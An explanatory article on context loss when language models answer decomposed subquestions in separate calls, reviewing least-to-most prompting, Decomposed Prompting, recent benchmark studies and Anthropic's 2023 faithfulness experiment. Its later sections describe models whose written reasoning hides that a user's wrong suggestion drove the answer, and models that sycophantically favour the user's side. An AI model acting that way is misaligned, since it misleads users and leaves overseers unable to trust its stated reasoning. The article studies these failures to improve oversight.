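# Context loss when language models answer decomposed subquestions in separate calls

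## What a separate call can and cannot see

In question decomposition, a person or a language model splits a hard question into subquestions, the model answers them, and a last step combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. A developer can run all of this in one stretch of text or send each subquestion to the model in a separate call. Separate calls make each piece of work easier to inspect, but the model may have to answer a subquestion without a fact that appeared only in the original question. Context loss is error that occurs because a person or model had to answer or judge without information the task needed.

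A call is a single exchange in which a program sends text to a language model and the model writes a reply. The context is all the text available to the model while it writes: the instructions, any worked examples, the question, and what the model has written so far. Each call starts with a fresh context, so text from other calls reaches the model only if the program copies it in. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

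In a separate call, the model still has what it learned in training, so it can answer some subquestions without the original context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for separate subquestion calls whose worked examples show the difference. One example asks for the height of the Eiffel Tower and gives a figure. Another asks for the name of "the dog", which the model can't identify from training alone, and the sample answer is "Unknown".

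### One problem in one context

A small arithmetic problem from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates most of what can go wrong. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together.

The usual way to have a model solve this is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step in one context before it answers. It writes that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, then that the two of them have 5 + 7 = 12. Every step can draw on the problem statement because the statement is in the same context.

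Splitting the problem into subquestions doesn't change this as long as all the text stays in one context. Zhou and colleagues split it into two subquestions, how many apples Anna has and how many the two have together, and answer both in the same passage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this chain-of-thought decomposition, in which a single context holds the original question, the subquestions and the subanswers.

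### The three stages of factored decomposition

Factored decomposition moves the subquestions into separate calls. In the version that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested, the work has three stages:

- **Decomposition.** The model reads the whole question and writes a list of subquestions. Some of them may contain a gap where the answer to another subquestion belongs.
- **Subquestion answering.** The program sends each subquestion without a gap to the model in a fresh context. The subanswers go back to the decomposing model, which fills gaps, drops or rewrites subquestions, and hands over the next ones. The two stages alternate until the model signals that it has what it needs.
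- **Recomposition.** The model gets the original question again, this time with the list of subquestions and subanswers, and gives the final answer.

In one demonstration, the original question is about the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA scoring record. The second subquestion is about the wife of whoever the first answer names. Once that name is filled in, the subquestion becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", which a model can answer from general knowledge without seeing the original question.

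In this process, only the calls between the first and last lack the original problem. This does no harm for the basketball question, but it does for the question about Anna and her apples, because the facts about them appear only in the problem.

### How much a subquestion call contains

Designs differ a good deal in what they put into those middle calls. The option that provides the most context is to copy the original problem into every one. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this re-grounding. The call about Anna's apples then has all the facts that a single context would have had.

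Other methods pass earlier subanswers to later calls. How much this helps depends on how much of the working those subanswers include. Suppose one call has found how many apples Anna has, and the next must find the total. If the first subanswer includes both the sum 2 + 5 = 7 and the fact that Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, the model can infer that Elsa has 5. If the subanswer is only "Anna has 7 apples", the model cannot work out Elsa's number or the total.

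For questions about a long text, a call can contain the subquestion and all or part of a source document. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for finding out which placebo a medical trial used. One step finds the most relevant section of the trial's paper, and the next step answers from that section. When the answer is wrong, a developer can check the record to see whether the program picked the wrong section or misread the right one. If it picked the wrong section, the answering call did not contain the information it needed.

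The smallest prompt contains only the subquestion, perhaps with some general instructions. *Recursive amplification*, a programming tutorial from Ought, the non-profit research lab where Reppert and colleagues worked, includes code that builds prompts this way. Its first exercise asks the reader to put the parent question back in. Without the parent question, the model cannot work out the answer to "How many apples does Anna have?" It will say that it does not know if it has good instructions, but may otherwise guess.

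An "Unknown" is visible in the record, but an error is harder to spot when one call passes the next a summary that looks complete. Suppose the first call must note the numbers in the problem and what the problem asks for, and the model writes "5, 2, total?". A model that gets only this note will probably add the numbers and answer 7. The numbers and the sum are right, but the note omits that the 2 is the difference between Anna's apples and Elsa's, so it looks like the number of apples somebody has. Because 7 is the number of apples Anna has, a person skimming the record might not notice the mistake.

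Both apple failures are illustrations, not measured results. Zhou and colleagues always show the model the complete problem, and "Unknown" and 7 are the answers one would expect without it. The instruction behind the bad note, however, comes from a real experiment. Bu and colleagues had models pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and compared this with an instruction that also demanded "every relationship stated between them". In their worst case, hiding the original problem from later calls lowered accuracy by 40.5 percentage points.

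A separate call can answer correctly without seeing the original question if the subquestion includes the facts it needs. "Anna has 2 more apples than 5. How many does she have?" gives 7. "One person has 5 apples and another has 7. How many do they have together?" gives 12. The second call does not need Elsa's name, only the two numbers and what to do with them.

Prompts for factored decomposition therefore explain at length how to phrase subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tell the decomposing model to write for someone who will never see the original problem. They forbid expressions like "the teacher" unless the subquestion explains which teacher, and they ask for relevant passages in full. The prompt in Ought's *Asking subquestions* likewise requires questions that "stand alone". Writing such questions is harder than it sounds, for people as well as models, because the writer can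 see the whole problem. "How many apples does Anna have?" seems clear to anyone who already knows about Elsa. Copying in more text is safer, but a subquestion that quotes the entire problem is no longer isolated from it.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Isolation removes useful facts, but the case for it rests on a quality of the model's answer other than correctness.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Either can be high when the other is low. A model that gets the note "5, 2, total?", adds the numbers and writes "5 + 2 = 7" has given a faithful account of a wrong answer. If another model met the same problem many times in training and would have given the correct answer, 12, whatever steps it wrote first, its working may be flawless and still have played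 no part in the answer.

Reasoning that conceals an influence is more worrying. Suppose the user adds "I think it's 7" to the apple problem. A model working in one context may write steps that end at 7 without mentioning the remark. Someone checking the steps would look for an arithmetic error and never learn that the remark caused it. A separate call that asks only for 2 more than 5 does not contain the user's opinion, so the opinion cannot influence the subanswer. But leaving out context can also remove the number of apples Elsa has. Whoever writes the subquestion has to separate the facts from the distractions, and the difference is sometimes not obvious.

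The protection is also incomplete. The recomposition call contains the original question, including the user's remark, so the model could still set the subanswers aside and agree with the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect the effect to be smaller than when the bias has shaped the reasoning itself. In their recomposition prompt, they tell the model that the subanswers are correct and that it should defer to them. This ties the final answer to the stated steps, as faithfulness requires. However, it also means the model is told to accept the 7 just when, with the whole problem available, it might have noticed that 7 cannot be the total. In their experiment, factored decomposition gave the most faithful reasoning of the methods they compared, with some loss of accuracy.

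### The factored cognition hypothesis

How much isolation must hurt the answers depends on the problems. If hard tasks can be divided into parts that need little information from one another, a careful writer of subquestions can add a sentence or two of background to each and lose almost nothing. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard tasks can be divided this way, into small and mostly independent subtasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues credit it to Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the idea in a 2018 talk about his work at Ought.

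The workers in that talk were people. Each gets a workspace containing one question, and perhaps 15 minutes to take notes, pass subquestions to other people, and reply. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the contributors as people "who don't know the big picture". Stuhlmüller wanted this isolation because, if nobody works on the problem for long, no reasoning can build up unrecorded in somebody's head. Isolation helps with faithfulness for much the same reason. He still wanted workers to have the material they needed, so his design lets a question include pointers, which are references to larger texts that a worker can open. For example, a worker asked why the protagonist of a novel crashed a car needs the novel, which is too long to paste into the question.

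Stuhlmüller's argument in favour is that workspaces of this kind can carry out any algorithm. People can multiply two large numbers by handing out multiplications of smaller ones and adding up the results. So if the method fails on a problem, it is because a series of short tasks could not come up with the right procedure, not because the workspaces could not run it. One of the cases he thought hardest was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has done the earlier exercises has learned the concepts and habits that make it manageable, but strangers with 15 minutes each would need all of that in writing. He said it was not entirely clear to him how to do this. One short clause restores everything the subquestion about apples lacked, but nobody knows how much text the textbook exercise would need. In notes published with the talk, he describes factored cognition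 as a research question about whether and how complex tasks break down into small meaningful pieces, which is a more cautious position than the word "hypothesis" suggests.

Missing context is a particular concern for researchers who work on oversight, meaning ways for people to check AI systems on tasks too hard for the people to do themselves. In recursive debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model. One system defends the answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. The defender then breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until they reach a claim narrow enough for the judge to rule on directly, called the leaf claim. The ruling on the leaf claim settles the debate. The advantage is that the judge never has to follow the whole argument, but this leaves the judge in much the same position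 as a model answering a subquestion in a separate call. A judge who gets only the leaf claim "Anna has 7 apples" cannot tell whether it is true. Debate protocols differ in how much else they give the judge.

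## Least-to-most prompting and methods that pass earlier answers forward

Least-to-most prompting, the method used on the problem about Elsa and Anna, splits a hard question across several calls but copies the earlier subquestions and subanswers into each new call, so later calls lose very little context. Other methods send each subquestion without the earlier ones or their answers. Comparing results from the two approaches gives a fair idea of which tasks a developer can split safely.

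### How the prompts grow

Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most prompting" from educational psychology, where a teacher uses a progressive series of prompts to help a student learn a skill. They wanted language models to solve problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt. In the first stage, the prompt contains examples of problems broken into parts, followed by the new problem, and the model lists simpler subproblems. In the second stage, the program sends these subproblems to the model one at a time. Each prompt contains some fixed worked examples, the earlier subproblems with their answers, and the next subproblem. The original problem comes last, so the model answers it with all the earlier work in the prompt and needs no separate step to combine the answers.

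One task used to test least-to-most prompting is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The first call covers only "think, machine" and gives "ke". The second prompt includes that result, so the model only has to add the "g" from "learning". A list of twelve words takes eleven calls, and each call after the first adds one letter to the previous call's answer.

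The first call contains only two of the words, which are all it needs. For arithmetic and reading questions, where a subquestion may make no sense without the story or passage, the program puts that text above the subquestions. Least-to-most prompting therefore divides a problem into subquestions without having the model answer each one in isolation. This avoids the failures in the apple example, but it loses the protection that isolation gives against a misleading remark in the problem.

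### Results with code-davinci-002

The main experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. Current models are far stronger, so the percentages matter mostly as history.

| Task | Chain of thought (% correct) | Least-to-most (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, football passages | 59.56 | 73.42 |
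| DROP, other passages | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |

On the letter task, chain of thought has to join all twelve letters at once, while least-to-most prompting adds them one by one. A longer prompt doesn't explain the difference, since chain of thought with eight worked examples instead of two still reached only 38.4% on the twelve-word lists.

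SCAN is a test in which the model translates commands into actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the length split, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. Zhou and colleagues did no training and used only 8 examples of how to split a command and 14 of how to translate one. Chain of thought did no better here than a prompt without reasoning, which scored 16.7%.

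Zhou and colleagues used the questions with numerical answers from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. One passage lists 93,000 Mormons, 25,000 Jewish adherents and 12,000 Muslims, and the question is how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With chain of thought, the model took 25,000 as the number of Muslims and answered 68,000. With a separate subquestion for each group, it found both numbers and answered 81,000. The model had the same passage both times, so it can benefit from answering one small question at a time even when no context is withheld.

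The 62.39% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, comes from a prompt that merges the two stages. The model wrote the subquestions and their answers in one pass, and a follow-up request only asked for the final answer. The score is therefore a result for chain-of-thought decomposition and gives little evidence about separate calls. The gain came from the longer problems, and on two-step problems the method did slightly worse than chain of thought (74.53% against 76.68%). When Zhou and colleagues wrote separate prompts for the two stages, with more and better examples, least-to-most prompting scored 68.01% and chain of thought 68.61%. They also found that the model could solve nearly every problem it had missed once a person supplied a good decomposition, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the right subquestions.

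### Mistakes in combining the pieces

Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands in the SCAN length split, and Zhou and colleagues examined all of them. The model split all 13 correctly but made mistakes when translating them. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to an expression with "around". For example, it correctly translated "run around right" as a turn and a run, repeated four times, but for "run around right thrice" it wrote nine repetitions instead of twelve. In the other seven, it read "after" as "and". "After" reverses the order, so "walk after run" means run first and then walk. Given "run opposite left thrice after run around left twice", the model translated both halves correctly but joined them in the wrong order.

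These errors arose when the model combined pieces it had already translated correctly. They aren't context loss, since the prompts contained every word the model needed. Any method that splits a task risks such errors, however much text it copies forward.

On DROP, by contrast, 13 of the 20 failures that Zhou and colleagues sampled came from a wrong subanswer, 4 from a bad decomposition and 3 from mistakes in the benchmark's own answers. One passage gives the share of a town's residents who reported two or more races in 2000 as 2.18%. The model added a neighbouring figure, 3.64%, and gave the subanswer 5.82%. The last subquestion asked for the share who did *not* report two or more races, and the model subtracted 5.82 from 100. It still had the passage and could have corrected the figure, but it relied on the earlier subanswer and so carried the error into the final answer.

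### Decomposed Prompting

In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the handlers that answer subquestions work with much less context. A decomposer model keeps the original question and the history of subquestions and answers. It writes one subquestion at a time and sends it to a handler, which is either a model call with its own worked examples for one kind of task or an ordinary program such as a search engine. The handler gets only its subquestion, plus the passage if the task is to read one. Khot and colleagues compare handlers to functions in a software library, which can be written without knowing what larger program will use them.

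Khot and colleagues tested this on a harder letter task, in which the model must join the letters at a given position, such as the third, from each name in a list. One handler separates the names, another finds the letter in each name, and another joins the letters. The handler working on "Nancy" doesn't need the other names. With text-davinci-002, another GPT-3 model, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew to five names, while chain-of-thought accuracy fell. To see whether the procedure alone explained the gain, they also wrote the same detailed procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt did worse than the separate handlers, and so did a least-to-most prompt with the same steps.

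"Decomposed Prompting" had similar success with reversing lists. The decomposer cuts a list in half and calls itself on each half until the pieces are short enough for the model to reverse reliably. In the reading task CommaQA-E, the facts are invented, so the model has to take them from the passage. Handlers that each saw the passage and one subquestion were again more accurate than chain of thought.

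Almost all the errors that Khot and colleagues found occurred in carrying out a subtask. One handler was given a numbered list of the letters in "Nancy" and answered "c" when asked for the third. Another named only two of the three films an invented writer had written, so the final answer missed an award. As in the SCAN failures, the handlers had the information they needed.

These results show no visible harm from isolation on such tasks, but it is less clear that isolation helped. Khot and colleagues attribute the improvement to better teaching, because a separate prompt has room for more examples of each subtask and can include examples that would never come up in a prompt for the whole task. A handler's prompt therefore differs from a chain-of-thought prompt in its examples as well as in the context it omits.

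Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36% to 50.6%, but this isn't evidence about isolation, because one handler got the entire word problem and reasoned through it in one context. A second handler then read the final number off the working. The improvement came from using this second handler instead of a crude program that looked for a number after the words "answer is".

For questions that require searching Wikipedia, the subquestions helped the system find better paragraphs. Searching with them beat a single search with the original question in all but one of the main comparisons, where the two were about equal. However, the subquestions served to guide the search, and the call that gave the final answer contained the full original question and the paragraphs from every search.

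### Phrases that change meaning with the sentence

In SCAN, "walk twice" always means WALK WALK, whatever else is in the command. In most language, meaning depends more on context. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, a group that includes some of the inventors of least-to-most prompting, observe in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) that researchers had applied the method only where the parts can be translated independently of their context. The group wanted to use it on CFQ, a benchmark for translating English questions into database queries.

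A program generated the questions in CFQ, and some are ungrammatical. In "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", the phrase "a art director" gives a person's occupation, so the query needs a condition that the person is an art director. In another question, which mentions "a art director and editor of M0", the same phrase describes the person's role on a particular film, so the query has to link the person to that film. If a call contained only the words "a art director", even a more capable model could only guess which translation was right.

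Drozdov and colleagues kept the sequence of growing prompts but changed the subproblems from fragments to complete sentences. The model starts with a simple one, such as "What was directed by M3", and works up to the full question, with the earlier translations still in the prompt. A program also chooses worked examples whose grammar resembles that of the new question. With code-davinci-002, the method averaged 95.0% accuracy on CFQ, using about 1% of the training set. The best earlier system had reached 90.9% after training on the full set. On a sample of 500 questions, the method scored 94.4% and chain of thought scored 87.2%.

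The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using complete sentences, because the examples differed too. But the ambiguity exists regardless of the scores, and a complete sentence is a natural way to remove it. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in factored decomposition, because a model in a separate call can't look back at an earlier translation.

### Direct and separate calls in 2026

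None of these experiments isolates the effect of separate calls, because the subquestions, worked examples or search results also change. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues come closer in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (February 2026). They fixed the subquestions in advance and checked each set by hand. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six benchmarks to answer from memory. The questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer depends on several facts in succession. One question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those cities is farthest north.

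The models answered each question in three ways. In the direct condition, a model got only the question. In the assistive condition, it also got the full list of subquestions and answered them all in one call. In the incremental condition, it got each subquestion in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in where needed. These calls did not include the original question or the other subquestions.

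The table gives the accuracy of two models from the study. Qwen2.5-72B is open-weight, and GPT-5.1 was the strongest model on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen: direct | Qwen: assistive | Qwen: incremental | GPT-5.1: direct | GPT-5.1: assistive | GPT-5.1: incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| Mintaka | 53.7 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 82.2 |
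| HotpotQA | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 70.7 |
| CRAG | 31.9 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| FRAMES | 17.4 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 65.9 |
| MuSiQue | 23.0 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

The subquestions helped Qwen a lot on some benchmarks, and asking them together or in separate calls made little difference. GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing from them. On all six benchmarks, it also did worse with separate calls than with the same subquestions in one call, by 8.2 points on MuSiQue and 0.8 on Bamboogle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, showed the same pattern, though the difference on Bamboogle was negligible.

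Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to do this kind of reasoning without a written plan. That would explain why the plan stops helping, but not why separate calls do worse than one. Context loss is a plausible reason. A model that answers everything in one call can use the original question to interpret a subquestion or detect an early answer that doesn't fit. In separate calls, a wrong early answer becomes part of the next subquestion, with nothing to indicate that it's wrong. The study doesn't measure how much of the drop context loss causes. The assistive prompts also included worked examples, which may account for some of the difference.

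For strong models, the most useful finding is that a model's direct answer was often wrong when it differed from the answer the model reached through subquestions. Madhwal and colleagues had models reply "I don't know" in such cases, and compared this with asking the model whether it was sure of its answer. In the results they report in detail, for three models on six benchmarks, disagreement detected errors better in 17 of 18 comparisons, on a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. It worked about equally well with one call or several, so this result doesn't favor isolation in particular. Disagreement also doesn't correct the errors it detects. In two thirds of the disagreements between direct and assistive answers that they examined in the strongest models, both answers were wrong.

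### Valid subquestions and wrong database queries

In knowledge questions, each answer simply fills a gap in the next subquestion, but the answers to database subquestions can be harder to combine. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (November 2026) reported a pilot study of text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a query in the database language SQL. They wrote 100 questions about a US government database of highway bridges. In the direct condition, a model wrote the query in one step. In the others, a manager model could split the question, solver models wrote a query for each subquestion, and a composer model merged these into one. Depending on the condition, the manager split only the questions that seemed to need it or was instructed to split by default.

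GPT-4o gave the correct result on 90% of questions with direct generation, 85% with selective splitting and 86% with splitting by default. Liao and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, and the study is too small to establish that splitting does harm. With a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, splitting by default corrected five wrong answers and made six right ones wrong, while the average time per question rose from 6.1 to 20.3 seconds.

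Human reviewers judged 250 of the 258 subquestions valid, so something must have gone wrong later. The ratings don't show whether the solvers wrote bad queries or the composer merged good ones badly, but in at least one case the merging was at fault. A question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The final query should have ranked all the states before cutting the list to 15. Instead, it cut the list first and ranked those 15 against each other, so a state that was 30th in the country by bridge age would have come out as 15th or higher. "Find the top 15 states" and "rank the states by bridge age" are both sensible subquestions. The mistake was in the order of the operations, much as when code-davinci-002 read "after" as "and" in SCAN.

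A better composer may help. In a smaller test on a database of California schools, Liao and colleagues had a stronger Claude model redo compositions that had failed a check. Accuracy with selective splitting rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of only two questions out of 30.

### Which tasks tolerate splitting

A task can be split across separate calls when each part has the same answer regardless of context and later steps need only that answer. Finding a letter in a name and looking up a country's capital are both like this. Trivia Creative Writing, in which a model writes a story that includes the answers to several trivia questions, comes close because the model can answer each question without knowing the others. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of splitting tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. On the five-question version of Trivia Creative Writing,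 a plan that allows independent subtasks to run in parallel scored 64.34, against 49.58 for chain of thought.

On the MATH benchmark, the parallel plan solved 48.02% of problems, compared with 50.11% for chain of thought and 52.13% for a plan that ran its steps in sequence. Liu and colleagues explain the parallel plan's lower score by noting that mathematical steps usually build on one another, but they did not test this explanation by varying what each call could see. The differences are small enough that a developer might care more about cost, since the parallel plan used about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the single-call methods.

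Splitting a question is riskier when a part depends on the rest for its meaning, as "a art director" does, or when the facts are only in the original problem, as with Anna's apples. Fuller subquestions or re-grounding can restore the missing context, but neither guarantees that the model will combine the answers correctly if the result depends on the order or scope of the steps. The bridge rankings and the SCAN errors show that a model can combine sound pieces wrongly. Checking each subquestion and subanswer separately would miss this mistake, so someone has to compare the combined answer with the original question.

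## The 2023 Anthropic experiment on faithfulness and accuracy

The main evidence that separate calls make a model's reasoning more faithful comes from an experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They put the same questions to one model using several methods, and recorded how often it was right and how much its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. They found that factored decomposition, in which the model answers subquestions in separate calls, made its reasoning more faithful but its answers less accurate. Isolating the subquestions may not fully explain either change, because the methods also differed in other ways, and the tests of faithfulness are indirect.

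### A question that splits cleanly

One of the questions was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. Under factored decomposition, the model listed two subquestions, one for each band's formation year. The program sent each to the model in a fresh context and got back 1996 and 2004. Neither subquestion contained a placeholder for the other's answer, so the program made no substitutions and ran no second round. The recomposition call contained the original question, the options "Yes" and "No", and the two years, and the model chose "Yes".

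Under chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote the same two subquestions and the same two dates in a single context, so isolation cost nothing here.

The experiment used an assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned from the same base model as Claude 1.3. The assistant produced five candidates for each reply, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picked the best. All the questions were multiple choice, with 300 from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, and the researchers kept only those with a yes-or-no answer. In StrategyQA, the model has to work out which steps a question needs. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

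Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same 14 questions as worked examples for every method. They originally chose the questions for factored decomposition, and added more when they noticed failures such as subquestions that made no sense in isolation. Factored decomposition therefore had a carefully tuned prompt, and a developer who skips this tuning may lose more accuracy than they did.

### The accuracy gap and its sampling error

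The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the two baselines, the model answered without writing any reasoning, either with the worked examples (few-shot) or without them (zero-shot).

| Method | HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 86.7 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
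| Factored decomposition | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| Few-shot | 77.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| Zero-shot | 77.0 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 72.8 |

Splitting a question into subquestions barely lowered accuracy when the text stayed in one context (from 86.0% to 85.6%). Moving the subquestions into separate calls lowered it by another 3.8 points.

Each benchmark score comes from 300 questions, so chance could plausibly produce any one of the gaps between the two kinds of decomposition, which run from 2.0 points on TruthfulQA to 5.0 on StrategyQA. The standard error of a score p on n questions, which is the typical size of the random error from testing only a sample of questions, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 83% on 300 questions, this is about 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3. Averaging over all four benchmarks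 halves the standard error of the difference to about 1.5 points, so the average gap of 3.8 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7.

The average gap is therefore probably real, especially since it runs in the same direction on all four benchmarks. The calculation treats the two scores as independent. Comparing them question by question would probably narrow the interval, but the result would still cover only one model and one set of prompts. In *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, the researchers wrote that they had "very low confidence" that the loss of accuracy would generalize.

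It's less certain that factored decomposition improved on answering with no reasoning. It led the few-shot baseline by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.6, but on OpenBookQA it trailed by 2.3 points. Many of these science questions may need only one fact that the model already knows, so subquestions would add little.

### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

Radhakrishnan and colleagues altered a model's stated reasoning, or the prompt, and checked whether its answer changed. They used this indirect test because researchers have no record of what really produced an answer, and so can't compare the stated reasoning with it.

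| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation sensitivity (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning, % (higher is better) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion, points (lower is better) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy lost when every worked example has answer A, points (lower is better) | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 (a gain) |

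The truncation test measures how much of the reasoning the model needs before it settles on its answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off at every step, starting with none, and asked for an answer each time. If the model says "Yes" about The Shins and Paramore before it has either date, the dates probably didn't decide the answer. The researchers plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, and took the area between that curve and 100%. The result is roughly the percentage of answers that differed from the full-reasoning answer, averaged over all the cutoff points. The scores are low partly because HotpotQA and StrategyQA have only two options, so a guess matches the full-reasoning answer about half the time.

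In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step of its own earlier reasoning and then rewrote the steps that followed. The researchers did this at three random places in each chain of thought and counted how often the final answer changed. In a chain of thought about what happens to a person who sees the full moon, the inserted mistake was that the person turns into a wolf or werewolf. Two steps later the model wrote that "nothing special happens", and it gave the same answer as before. Under factored decomposition, by contrast, the answer to whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites changed from yes to no after a false subanswer that spiders don't eat pests.

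Even with factored decomposition, corrupting the reasoning changed the model's answer in only 33.6% of samples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. By that standard, about half of the serious errors still had no effect on the answer.

The middle column of the table helps separate the effect of asking subquestions from the effect of isolating them. In the corruption test, asking subquestions in one context produced most of the improvement, raising the share of changed answers by 19.1 points. Separate calls added only 4.9 points. But truncation sensitivity hardly changed until the subquestions went into separate calls.

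Isolation may not explain all of even these later gains. Only factored decomposition instructs the model to defer to the subanswers. In the other two methods, the last request asks for the most likely answer given the text above. A model told to trust a list of facts will probably follow a false one more often, wherever the facts came from. The experiment did not test chain-of-thought decomposition with the same instruction, which would have shown how much the instruction matters.

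Context loss can also raise a faithfulness score. Suppose the model would answer correctly with no reasoning, but one isolated call misunderstands its subquestion and the final call accepts the mistake. When the researchers cut that subanswer, the final answer changes back to the correct one, and the truncation score goes up. The higher score fits the definition of faithfulness, since the stated reasoning did produce the wrong answer. But some of the gain in faithfulness may come from the same errors that lowered accuracy, and the published figures don't show how much.

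### A wrong suggestion from the user

The clearest evidence for isolation comes from a test in which the researchers added a remark from a user who favors a particular wrong option but is curious what the model thinks. The model never mentioned the remark in the reasoning they read, so when the remark changed an answer, the stated reasoning left out the cause.

The few-shot baseline lost 16.6 points of accuracy, chain of thought lost 21.3, and chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1. The model was more vulnerable when it wrote out its reasoning in a context that contained the suggestion than when it answered straight away. Factored decomposition lost 9.2 points, 12.1 fewer than chain of thought. With 1,200 questions, that difference is about five times the standard error, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the accuracy gap.

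Subtracting these losses from the ordinary scores leaves factored decomposition at 72.6%, chain of thought at 64.7% and chain-of-thought decomposition at 56.5%. A developer who cares only about accuracy might still choose separate calls if users often suggest wrong answers. On these figures, factored decomposition becomes more accurate than chain of thought once about 35% of questions include a wrong suggestion, assuming the rest include no suggestion. The threshold is higher if some users suggest the right answer, because a model that follows suggestions benefits from correct ones.

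The test with "A" as the answer to every worked example showed much less. The researchers reordered the options in the examples, then tested the model on questions whose correct answer was not "A". The few-shot baseline lost 7.1 points, but all three methods with written reasoning stayed within 3 points of their usual accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the 2.1-point gain for factored decomposition to noise and saw no significant difference between the three methods. Leaving out questions with the answer "A" also removed half of the two-option questions, so the test had less data.

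Where chain-of-thought decomposition ranks depends on how the tests are combined, because it clearly beat chain of thought in the corruption test but did worse when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rescale and average the scores, which puts it in the middle, but they make no claim about which test matters most. Factored decomposition has the best figure in every row, so it ranks first however the tests are weighted.

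### The calls that still contain the suggestion

Separate calls reduced the harm from a wrong suggestion but didn't eliminate it. The decomposing model still reads the suggestion before it chooses the subquestions, and the recomposing model reads it too. The experiment doesn't show which of them accounts for the remaining 9.2 points.

An experiment by Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, gives some idea of how much it matters what the final call contains. LLaMA-2-70B-chat rewrote each prompt to remove the user's opinion, then answered from the rewritten version. This raised accuracy on 200 trivia prompts from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% it scored on prompts with no added opinion. When the final call also included the original prompt, accuracy was 74.5%. Including the opinion therefore removed about a third of the improvement, although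 that share is very uncertain with only 200 prompts.

Opinions visible in the prompt also influence newer models. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B which side was right in 60 disputes between a user and another person, such as roommates who disagree about the dishes. Both models tended to favor whichever side the prompt labeled as the user's. Telling them to ignore this label didn't solve the problem, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user.

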